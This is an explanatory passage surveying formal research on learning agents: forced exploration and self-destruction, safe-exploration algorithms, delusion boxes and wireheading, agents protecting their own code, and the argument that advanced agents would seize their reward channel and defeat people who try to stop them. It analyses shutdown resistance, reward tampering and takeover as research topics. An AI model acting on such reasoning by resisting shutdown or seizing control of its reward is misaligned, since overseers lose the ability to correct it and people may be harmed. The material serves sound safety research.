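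A plan that takes several steps needs one more argument, because the imagined reward is delayed and might not be worth the wait. Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the argument one step at a time. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, then infinitely often one more step would bring maximal reward in the imagined environment, so the agent must eventually take that step.

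This argument applies however unlikely success is, because the asymptotic guarantee covers every computable environment, even implausible ones. By contrast, a Bayes-optimal agent would pull the lever again only if it thought success likely enough to justify the risk.

The theorem follows because, if an event is accessible infinitely often, the agent infinitely often carries out the policy that can cause it. Each separate attempt succeeds with probability at least ε, so the probability that the event has not happened after N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1 per cent, this is 37 per cent after a hundred attempts and about 0.004 per cent after a thousand. Therefore, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

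Weakly asymptotically optimal agents satisfy a slightly weaker theorem, in which the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. "Regularly" means in a positive fraction of all steps in the long run. If an agent had a chance to destroy itself only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the strong theorem would apply, but the weak one would not.

### Destruction or incapacity

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They do not define destruction, because any simple definition has awkward cases. For example, an agent that stops receiving rewards may have arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine. The theorem holds for every event, so it holds under any definition of destruction.

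"Incapacitated" is more debatable, since a chess program cannot destroy itself and yet has not lost anything. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer harm itself, and mention that psychiatric hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. An agent might instead have protected itself so well that it is no longer in danger. But if it could dismantle those protections in some fixed number of steps, its destruction would still be accessible, and it would eventually try dismantling them.

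The danger may instead shrink with each attempt, which is less worrying. If the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal and each later attempt is half as risky as the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. There is then no fixed ε, so destruction counts as inaccessible even though the agent has not lost any abilities.

The theorem also gives no time by which harm must occur. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and each exploration has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. The agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, but it has an 87 per cent chance of surviving the first million steps, and that chance falls to one half only after about 10^30 steps. The theorem alone therefore does not show that such an agent would come to harm within any period that matters to people.

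Experiments show that the harm can come early. Cohen and colleagues put approximations of Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent in a 10 × 10 grid where each tile had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three explored until they fell into traps, while an agent called Mentee, which left exploration to a mentor, avoided them. These agents could plan only six steps ahead and did not know at the start which tiles were dangerous, so their failure is weak evidence about better-informed agents.

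The theorem's broadest assumption is that the agent must succeed in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he worried that he might be missing a great opportunity. An agent that is allowed to rule out such possibilities in advance does not have to test them. The theorem is therefore better evidence against asymptotic optimality as a design goal than against learning in dangerous environments. Cohen and colleagues themselves conclude that the field needs a different formal goal.

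### Optimal behaviour without options

Turner and colleagues found that, for most reward functions, agents maximising average reward avoid shutdown if they know the true dynamics. An agent that must learn the dynamics can still be shut down, even if it is sure to learn to act optimally, because that guarantee applies only to the options it still has once it has learned. If shutdown is permanent and remains accessible, the agent will have tried it by then. This holds for every reward function that satisfies the no-heaven assumption, so agents with very different goals all lose the options that the power-seeking theorems predict they would keep.

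The agent does not avoid acquiring power either. Taking control of a laboratory is also an event, so the agent will eventually do it unless it loses the opportunity first, possibly by being destroyed.

A Bayes-optimal agent can keep its options by not exploring, as it does in the trap example when p is below one half. AIXI may survive for the same reason, since it can stop exploring while it is still wrong about its environment. However, this protection fails if the agent wrongly believes that the untried action is probably safe. An agent that must learn how its environment works therefore has to risk losing its options to find out what they are worth.

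### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Most theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, avoids this conflict by assuming an ergodic environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that researchers present this as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems; a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot repair itself.

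The assumption matters most for guarantees about regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. A learning algorithm has sublinear regret if its average loss per step shrinks to zero. In the trap example, an agent that falls into the trap can still be asymptotically optimal, but it loses 0.5 per step forever, so its regret is about 500 after a thousand steps and keeps growing at the same rate.

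Leike and colleagues connect the two measures through a condition called recoverability. An environment is recoverable if, once t is large, even an agent that has followed the worst possible policy until step t can switch to the optimal one and lose almost nothing in future value. In a recoverable environment with well-behaved discounting, any agent whose expected gap shrinks to zero also has sublinear regret. The condition is hard to meet when γ is constant. If a mistake always takes three steps to undo, those steps always make up the same share of the agent's discounted future, so the loss never shrinks. Leike and colleagues therefore also consider agents that become more far-sighted over time.

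When regret is defined relative to earlier errors, the agent may make catastrophic mistakes as long as it does as well as possible afterwards. Plaut and colleagues count this as a less obvious way of assuming that errors are recoverable. Asymptotic optimality allows catastrophic mistakes on the same condition. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied agents that can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

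Assuming ergodicity also removes most of the reason to seek options. If an agent can always get from any state to any other and maximises average reward over an unlimited future, it has the same long-run options everywhere, so every state has the same POWER. Results about learning in ergodic environments therefore give no evidence about whether learning agents preserve their options.

Cohen and colleagues compare assuming that an environment is ergodic with assuming that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. An algorithm that assumes normal errors often performs only slightly worse when the errors are not normal. But an algorithm designed for an ergodic environment may fail catastrophically in other environments, because it does not account for catastrophes.

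### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel instead require the agent to keep a way back. The agent starts in a home state and explores using an outbound policy. At a random time T, someone may recall it, and it then switches to a return policy. If b(h) is the agent's probability for hypothesis h about the dynamics, the outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies:

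Σ over h of b(h) × P( agent gets home | h, outbound policy until T, return policy afterwards ) ≥ δ

The designer chooses the safety level δ, and the agent picks the policy that explores best among those that meet the condition. The algorithm therefore preserves the agent's options by design, because an agent that can get home can still reach everything it could reach from home. The condition does not depend on the agent's goal.

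Marking individual states or actions as safe is one of three simpler conditions that Moldovan and Abbeel explain would not work. It fails because the danger can depend on how often the agent uses them. If a bridge has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing, an agent has an 81 per cent chance of completing one round trip, but only a 66 per cent chance of completing two.

The condition also requires a single return policy for all hypotheses, just as uninformed POWER requires one policy for all of them. Having a way back under each hypothesis is not enough, because the agent may know that one of two paths leads home without knowing which, and a wrong choice may be fatal.

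The third alternative plans with average dynamics. Suppose a gate on the way home either always opens or never does, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Under the average dynamics, each attempt to open the gate has a 50 per cent chance of success, so the agent expects to get through eventually, but its actual chance is 50 per cent however often it tries. Planning with averages therefore makes the agent too bold here, although it made an agent too cautious in the earlier trap example.

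Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their program plans on average dynamics but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition, so its estimate of the chance of return is never higher than the true chance. At the gate, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt, which lowers the estimate from 1 to 0, while the true chance is 0.5. Half the penalty would give exactly 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise found that the penalty in their experiments was twice as large as necessary.

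They first tested the program in grid worlds whose squares had heights from 1 to 5. The agent could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see a square's height only from a neighbouring square. In one case, the agent at first avoided a move because the squares it had seen offered no way back, then made the move after seeing more of the map. In randomly generated grids, it uncovered a larger share of the squares than ordinary explorers, which often got stuck.

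The second test simulated a rover on a real stretch of Martian terrain measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy, and how long it took to plan each step.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
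|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety condition | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover that used average dynamics with δ at 0.98 did just as badly. Among the safe explorers, those allowed more risk learned more. However, these figures come from one piece of terrain and do not measure how often a rover with δ at 0.70 would be lost.

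The safety level also does not limit the total risk of an expedition. The program makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as home, so δ applies to each plan separately. If an agent took fifty independent risks of 2 per cent each, it would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving them all. An agent that never stopped taking risks of a fixed size would eventually be lost, by the same calculation as the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

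The condition also relies on the agent having accurate beliefs. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) notes that Moldovan and Abbeel's agent must know in advance how the visible features of a state determine its dynamics, as the rover knows which slopes it can climb. The paper's own method instead learns the dynamics of actions it has already established as safe, and applies what it learns to similar actions elsewhere. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that needs less computation and has a similar guarantee that the agent can return. With high probability, the agent explores everything it can reach safely and does not get stuck.

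Exploring all of the safely reachable region is a more modest goal than asymptotic optimality, and an agent that pursues it gives up some opportunities. In the trap example, suppose the untried action returns the agent to its starting point if it is good. With p at 0.6, a Bayes-optimal agent tries it, but an agent with δ at 0.9 refuses. The second agent would also refuse a one-way door to somewhere much better, even if it knew exactly what was on the other side.

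An agent built this way might also resist being switched off. If its model includes the possibility of being switched off far from home, that outcome counts as a failure to return, so the condition favours outbound policies that prevent it. Designers could avoid this by choosing a home state in which switching the agent off does no harm. For example, Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough for the helicopter to land safely whenever someone shuts it down.

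## Universal agents offered control of their own observations

An agent exploring its surroundings may discover that it can change its own sensor readings. A robot might tape a photograph over its camera or reset the counter that records its reward. If the agent's goal depends only on its observations, it could then achieve the goal without changing anything else in the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which agents would do this and how they would act if something could also change their code. It compares four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions, which makes it a small test of instrumental convergence. According to the *Delusion Box* wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky had previously argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

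### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box, which can alter observations before they reach the agent:

observation = d( inner observation )

Each action has two parts, an ordinary action sent to the inner environment and the program d that the box will run. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, so it has to learn about the box as it would learn about any other feature of the dynamics.

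The box represents any such shortcut, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes it as a formal version of wireheading. The term comes from rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) classifies further shortcuts that become available as an agent like AIXI becomes part of its environment.

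The four agents differ in what gives them utility and when it counts.

| Agent | Source of utility | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Equally over a fixed number of future steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once | Half as much for each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Equally over a fixed number of future steps |
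| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the less probable its history was under its prior | At a single step, a fixed distance ahead |

AIXI is a reward-seeking agent of this kind, and the knowledge-seeking agent is a variant of Orseau's original surprise-seekers.

### Which agents use the box

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. So the agent will certainly use the box once:

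P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

This threshold is 67 per cent if r̄ is 0.5 and 91 per cent if r̄ is 0.9. But an agent that can go back to work after a failed attempt needs much less confidence. If its work reliably gives a reward of 0.5 and γ is 0.9, it tries the box when P is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, because this is the same as the earlier choice between a safe action and an untried one whose bad case is reversible.

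The goal-seeking agent can program the box to show it the observations that count as success. Suppose this takes three steps and reaching the goal in the inner environment takes ten. Since utility halves with each step of delay, the agent uses the box once P is above 2^(3 − 10), which is less than 1 per cent. The box has no advantage if producing the false observations takes as long as the real task.

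The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to give itself an easily predictable sequence of observations, such as a constant one. A good predictor makes about log₂(1/w) errors while learning an environment with prior weight w. If all environments that contain a box have a combined weight of 1/1,000, the agent makes about ten errors before it is convinced that it has one. It would make about a thousand errors while learning to predict a complicated world with a weight of 2^(−1,000). Once it is convinced that it has a box, it can block out that world and avoid most of those errors.

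The knowledge-seeking agent may experiment with the box but will not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself and only the inner environment can help it rule out further hypotheses. This assumes that the box runs a deterministic program. A box that could generate random noise would attract an agent that values surprise, just as a detuned television does, but it would not attract KL-KSA.

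Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", with proofs where possible. For the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents, the inequalities establish the conclusion on the assumption that exploration has already made the agent confident enough that the box exists. An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior might never explore enough to find the box. The argument about prediction errors makes its conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it. The argument about knowledge-seeking covers only an agent that plans with the true dynamics, though Ring and Orseau expect an agent that must learn the dynamics to behave similarly.

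### When the agent's own code is at stake

Nothing can damage these four agents while they use the box. Orseau and Ring's companion paper from the same year, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, considers agents that can rewrite their own code in an environment that can read it. Ring and Orseau call such an agent mortal because it could turn itself into a program that no longer maximises its original utility.

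One test for such agents is the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* defines it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get in any other way, on the condition that the agent makes itself unable to do anything except some default action. A reward-maximising agent accepts, but if it is wrong about the offer, it gets very little reward and can no longer act to improve its situation.

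For an agent that must learn, the gambit may therefore be a trap. With the same rewards as in the earlier trap example, the agent accepts if it thinks the offer is more than 50 per cent likely to be genuine. Reward cannot tempt the knowledge-seeking agent in this way, because its utility does not depend on reward.

In the delusion-box paper, the environment can read and change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau introduce a fifth agent for comparison, a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like this survival agent.

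The result assumes restrictive conditions. The reward-seeking agent already knows the true environment, it can alter its reward without losing any other information, and the only program that can replace it is a simpleton that makes the box report a reward of 0. With its original code, the agent always sets its reward to 1. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it has the same utility as an agent whose utility is 1 when its code is intact and 0 otherwise, whatever task the designers meant to reward.

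The result depends heavily on what the replacement does, because the reward-seeking agent protects its code only when it expects to lose reward otherwise. If the simpleton left the box reporting 1, the agent would have no reason to prevent its own replacement. In the Simpleton Gambit, it even replaces itself.

Ring and Orseau expect a reward-seeking agent that has to learn its environment to behave like the survival agent in the limit. But one of their arguments shows that a survival agent that has to learn can stop exploring, as AIXI can. If an action deletes the agent's code for one step before restoring it, the agent eventually stops trying that action, so it never finds out whether the action later becomes harmless. Agents that have to learn their environment therefore may not end up behaving like agents that already know it.

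Unlike the reward-seeking agent, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations to use the box, which also hides any threats from them. Ring and Orseau think the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might instead pursue its goal in the inner environment, unless that is too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent would make prediction errors while watching for danger, so it may prefer not to watch, even though this could shorten its life.

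The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to keep its code intact, because it must act intelligently to keep learning. But survival alone is not enough, since an agent locked in an empty room would survive and learn nothing. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a simplified agent that already knows the true environment and gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it.

An agent has a reason to protect its code only if it recognises that the code can change. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes two ways of predicting a policy's consequences. A self-corruption aware prediction includes later changes to the agent's policy, while an unaware one assumes that the agent will always follow its present policy.

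Suppose one course of action gives a reward of 1 per step, but someone replaces the agent's program after the first step and the agent gets nothing from then on. Another course gives 0.5 per step with no such risk. The aware and unaware agents have the same goal and the same discount factor, γ = 0.9. The unaware agent values the two courses at 10 and 5 and picks the first, while the aware agent values them at 1 and 5 and picks the second.

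### Which behaviours the agents share

In the cases that Ring and Orseau analyse, all four agents have some reason to preserve their code, but the sample is small and the environments were designed for the argument. Only three of the agents consistently use the box. The agents differ even more in their interest in the outside world. The reward-seeking agent watches it for threats, the prediction-seeking agent prefers not to observe it, and the knowledge-seeking agent wants to study it.

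The box makes shutdown avoidance more common than the theorems of Turner and colleagues imply. They found that some reward functions make shutdown the best choice. Suppose designers use such a function, giving an agent 0.9 per step for staying switched off when its best alternative gives 0.8. The agent accepts shutdown if it has no box, but refuses if it has one it can safely keep using, because it can then get 1 per step by staying on. Only a shutdown reward of 1, the maximum, could make it indifferent.

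The same box makes other options less valuable. An agent that already gets the maximum reward from the box gains nothing from being able to choose among many outcomes, unless some of them help it protect itself and the box. So an agent can try to preserve itself even when it has no reason to pursue most of its other options.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended. Here, "as intended" means only that the agent investigates the actual world instead of deceiving itself. Like KL-KSA, it could still run harmful experiments on people.

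### Utility defined over a model of the world

Hibbard's reply is to define utility over what the agent believes about the world. He gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not about what he sees. His agent first learns a model q, the program that best combines a high prior probability with a good fit to its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates:

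utility(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Each z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. If the agent blinds itself, it becomes less certain about those states and expects to make worse choices.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, a bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. At each step the agent guesses the bit's next value, and it can overwrite its observation of the bit. If it watches the bit, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. The table compares utility that depends on the actual bit with utility that depends on the observation.

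| The guess must match | Average if the agent watches | Average if it always overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The bit in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Defining utility over the model removes the reward for self-deception, but the agent still needs a reason to keep observing. Once it has learned when the bit may change, it needs to look only then, so it loses nothing by overwriting its observations on the other three steps. In Hibbard's other example, a hidden pattern has a 1 per cent chance of changing unexpectedly at every step. The agent therefore always has something to monitor, and Hibbard proves that it never uses the box. He acknowledges that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

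This change does not remove the other instrumental incentives. In the first example, the agent's average utility would fall by 0.375 if someone permanently covered its sensor, so the agent has a reason to protect the sensor. Hibbard suggests that such agents may also have an incentive to improve their ability to observe their environment.

He also proves that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function to deceive itself. The agent judges any change by its current utility function, and its current policy already chooses the best available future by that standard. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, which rules out the Simpleton Gambit. It also assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and optimises perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that imperfect optimisation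 can make a self-modifying agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially, while inaccurate knowledge alone does not cause future misalignment.

Inaccurate knowledge can still make the agent pursue its goal badly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves trying to dry their hair. Hibbard has the agent follow a separate training utility until its model is accurate enough, but someone has to decide when that is. Even then, the model may treat a coincidence as a cause. If the hidden pattern happens to change whenever the agent takes a certain action, the agent may conclude that the action causes the change. An agent that plans with only its most probable model also ignores a trap that appears only in the second most probable one.

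Specifying the utility is the hardest part, because designers must do it before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes that they describe what they care about, such as the health of a person called John Smith, and let the agent find the matching part of its model. Designers who know nothing about the environment can't write such a description. Even a reasonable description may match nothing in the model, or several things, and the match may change as the agent learns more.

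Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They remove the agent's incentive to manipulate that evidence by restricting its actions. The restriction depends on the agent's beliefs, so designers do not have to list the forbidden actions in advance.

Hibbard's agent has no such restriction, so a wrong match could bring back the original problem. The description of John Smith's health might match either his actual health or the readings on his medical monitor. The first match corresponds to a distal hypothesis, about the fact itself, and the second to a proximal hypothesis, about the signal that reports it. While the monitor works, the two may agree so closely that the agent cannot tell from its observations which one the designers meant. If it picks the readings, it can maximise its utility by tampering with the monitor, even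 though its utility is defined over its model of the world.

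## The argument that advanced agents would intervene in their reward

An agent can learn what its designers want only from observations, which reach it through a physical channel such as a sensor or a keyboard. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent can never distinguish the message from what the message is about. An advanced agent would therefore probably take control of the channel, and it might harm people to keep that control. Unlike the power-seeking theorems, which count the goals of agents that already know their environment, this argument considers a single goal, reward, and derives power-seeking from the agent's uncertainty about where its reward comes from.

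### The box and the camera

Cohen and colleagues imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The number is always right, so a badly chosen objective cannot explain any problem that follows. The designers point a camera at the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect this reward, because nobody can give it an accurate simulation of the real world.

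In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses that the agent could form:

distal hypothesis: reward = the number on the box

proximal hypothesis: reward = the number the camera sees

"Distal" means far from the agent's computation, and "proximal" means close to it. As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so ordinary readings do not favor one over the other.

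If the agent starts with 10 per cent credence in the proximal hypothesis, it will still have 10 per cent credence in it after a million ordinary readings.

Now suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent covers the display with a card that reads "1". The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The camera records the card, so the reward is 1. If the agent allows for a 1 per cent chance of a freak reading, its credence in the proximal hypothesis rises from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent. A second test with the same result raises it to 99.9 per cent.

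The program calculates the reward from the image, so whenever the image and the box differ, the reward matches the image. The test therefore could not have favoured the distal hypothesis. That hypothesis may still be right about what the designers wanted, but it incorrectly predicts the reward, which is what the agent maximises.

Other hypotheses are even more proximal. Reward might be the number sent down a particular wire, or the value in a particular memory cell. The agent doesn't have to decide between these, because a card in front of the camera puts a 1 in all of those places. The same problem can arise without a camera. If a person types in how satisfied they are, the agent may conclude that its goal is either their satisfaction or the typing.

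### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from this ambiguity to their conclusion.

| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| 1. An advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | The agent considers the proximal hypothesis |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and plans rationally in light of them | It runs a test if the test is worthwhile |
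| 3. It has no strong bias towards the distal hypothesis | It finds the proximal hypothesis likely enough to test |
| 4. An experiment that separates the hypotheses costs little | The test is worthwhile |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it | Some course of action gives the agent lasting control of its reward |
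| 6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | People who try to stop the agent fail |

The first four assumptions imply only that the agent would come to believe the proximal hypothesis and want to intervene in the provision of reward. The fifth and sixth imply that it could intervene successfully and keep its reward high whatever people do. None of the six is about harm to people. One reader of a later essay by Cohen followed the argument as far as intervention, but thought the catastrophic conclusion needed further assumptions.

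That essay, Cohen (2022), *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends each assumption and estimates how likely it is to fail. Cohen does not claim that current systems, or even human-level ones, meet all six. He uses "sufficiently advanced" to describe an agent that could take over the world if it wanted to. The sixth assumption is then true almost by definition, and the doubt is instead about whether anyone will build such an agent.

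### When a test is worthwhile

Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work and covering the display takes up one step. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can then get 1 per step instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.4. If the distal hypothesis is true, it loses one step's reward of 0.6 and returns to work. With 10 per cent credence in the proximal hypothesis and N steps to go, testing is worthwhile if:

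0.1 × 0.4 × N > 0.9 × 0.6

This holds when N is above 13.5, so an agent with at least 14 steps ahead of it runs the test. An agent that discounts future reward over an unlimited lifetime runs the test only if its discount factor γ is above about 0.926. With γ at 0.9, it would test only if its credence were above 13 per cent.

The result changes if a mistake is irreversible. Suppose the agent loses all its future reward if it covers the display and the distal hypothesis is true. The right-hand side becomes 0.9 × 0.6 × N, so patience makes no difference, as in the earlier trap example. The agent tests only if its credence in the proximal hypothesis is above 60 per cent.

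Designers could try to create such a risk by announcing that they will shut down any agent that touches the camera. They would presumably do so whichever hypothesis was true. Let d be the chance that a test leads to permanent shutdown. For an agent with a long future, the reward lost during the test itself is negligible, so testing is worthwhile if:

(1 − d) × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6) > 0.6

This requires d to be below 6.25 per cent. An agent that foresees a larger risk does honest work instead, however far ahead it plans.

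This is the best objection to the fourth assumption, and it shows that the assumption covers more than the materials a test requires. Cohen replies that anyone who claims testing has large downsides for the agent must show that no test avoids them, which is hard to show about an agent more inventive than its operators. The agent might alter one digit for one step, or find a test that looks like routine maintenance.

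The agent may not need to act at all to learn what determines its reward. If glare on the lens makes the program misread 0.6 as 0.8 and the reward is 0.8, the agent can tell that its reward follows the program's reading, not the actual number. Cohen makes a similar point about training a program to recognise true statements. A single mislabelled statement in the data refutes the hypothesis that the labels track the truth, but not the hypothesis that they track what someone typed. So designers who rely on penalties must also keep the reward channel free of errors.

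The second assumption is less likely to hold for the approximate planners that people build. An agent that plans using average dynamics would value covering the display at 0.1 per step, compare that with 0.6, and never try it. An agent that uses Thompson sampling would cover the display about once in every ten draws. Cohen thinks such shortcuts will become rarer, because it is hard to act very competently without choosing sensibly what to learn. He accepts that exceptions are possible, since he designed one himself, a pessimistic agent. An agent that has to stay close to human behaviour may be another.

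### Whether a trained agent wants reward

This argument assumes that the agent is trying to maximise reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce such an agent. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't do both.

In many training methods, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was attending to rubbish and bins at the time, so the signal strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later, the robot learns that the button produces the signal. Pressing the button itself would strengthen its tendency to press buttons. If it now cares about tidy rooms, it can foresee that this would lead it to neglect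 them, so it leaves the button alone.

Turner also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward optimisers. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people do not make that their overriding aim. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

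In his reply, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can't know beforehand what earns points in the next game, so to do well it has to use its first attempts to find out what produces the score and the rest to act on what it found. Cohen regards this as deliberately optimising reward. An agent that had found this strategy so useful in games would at least consider it elsewhere.

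He also rejects the comparison with people, because humans have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, and so reward is not the only source of their goals. In the interview with Hear This Idea, he adds that evolution is slow and responds only to what has happened, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such a situation and train for it in advance.

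Readers of the essay raised two good points. One compared the agent to a monk who realises that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change what he cares about. The monk generates the hypothesis without adopting the goal. Another reader observed that someone who loves video games doesn't want points from cheating. That player behaves like a reward maximiser only if "reward" means the score they would have received without cheating, which is a distal hypothesis.

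Cohen answered that the argument applies to any agent that keeps revising its idea of success to fit the reward it observes and then pursues success, whatever the reason for its behaviour. Similarly, we can predict that someone who tries to break into the White House will be arrested without knowing their motives.

That answer is correct as a conditional, but it doesn't establish that the condition holds. The video games show that a capable agent has to use the score as evidence about what to do, but not that it would accept a score from a source it knew to be corrupt as the same kind of evidence. The argument applies to an agent whose final goal is the number it receives, such as AIXI. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and then seize its reward forever, unless its reward were something like a constant, but he thinks we can learn little about trained systems from AIXI.

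In 2023, Turner added a note restricting his essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without building a model of the environment. Cohen's argument concerns agents that plan with a learned model, so the two works overlap less than their titles suggest. Turner has since come to think that reward optimisers are somewhat more likely, partly because language models already know the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still does not expect ordinary training to produce them spontaneously.

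Turner's essay also includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want to control its reward button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values. An agent protecting its values would want nobody to press the button, while a reward maximiser would want it pressed all the time, but both would have reason to take it away from people. Controlling the button might therefore be a convergent instrumental goal even if Turner is right about final goals.

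### The bias an agent would need

The third assumption can fail even for an agent that pursues reward, if it considers the proximal hypothesis far too unlikely to test. Cohen expects this of a program that has only ever seen chessboards. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is simpler to state than the proximal hypothesis, which would have to describe a planet, a computer that simulates chess games and the memory cell that records who won. The program would also have trouble testing the proximal hypothesis, since all it can do is move pieces.

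We can estimate how strong the bias would have to be using AIXI's prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description. If a failed test loses only one step's reward, testing is worthwhile when the odds in favour of the proximal hypothesis are above 1.5/N.

| Steps ahead (N) | Extra bits that make the agent skip the test |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 20 |
| 1 billion | 30 |

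Ten extra bits of bias therefore offset a roughly thousandfold increase in how far ahead the agent plans. For the chess program, a description of the outside world would take far more than thirty bits. But an agent that works in the real world already has to model cameras, computers and people, so pointing to the camera may take only a few more bits than pointing to the box, or may even take fewer.

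One could reply that developers can keep their agents in small artificial worlds, as some already do for useful problems such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices. Cohen expects this to become less common. At present, a person has to notice that solving a problem in the small world would be useful in the real world, and a very advanced agent could notice this itself. He also expects developers to build agents on general world models that have already learned about computers and cameras.

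Designers could also make the proximal hypothesis more complicated on purpose. During training, they could hold up cards themselves and press a button that means "this reward is wrong". In the interview, Cohen points out that the proximal hypothesis could still fit if it were amended so that the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Each such measure makes the proximal hypothesis somewhat more complex and leaves the distal hypothesis unchanged. Cohen would like people to investigate whether enough of these measures could make an agent ignore the proximal hypothesis altogether.

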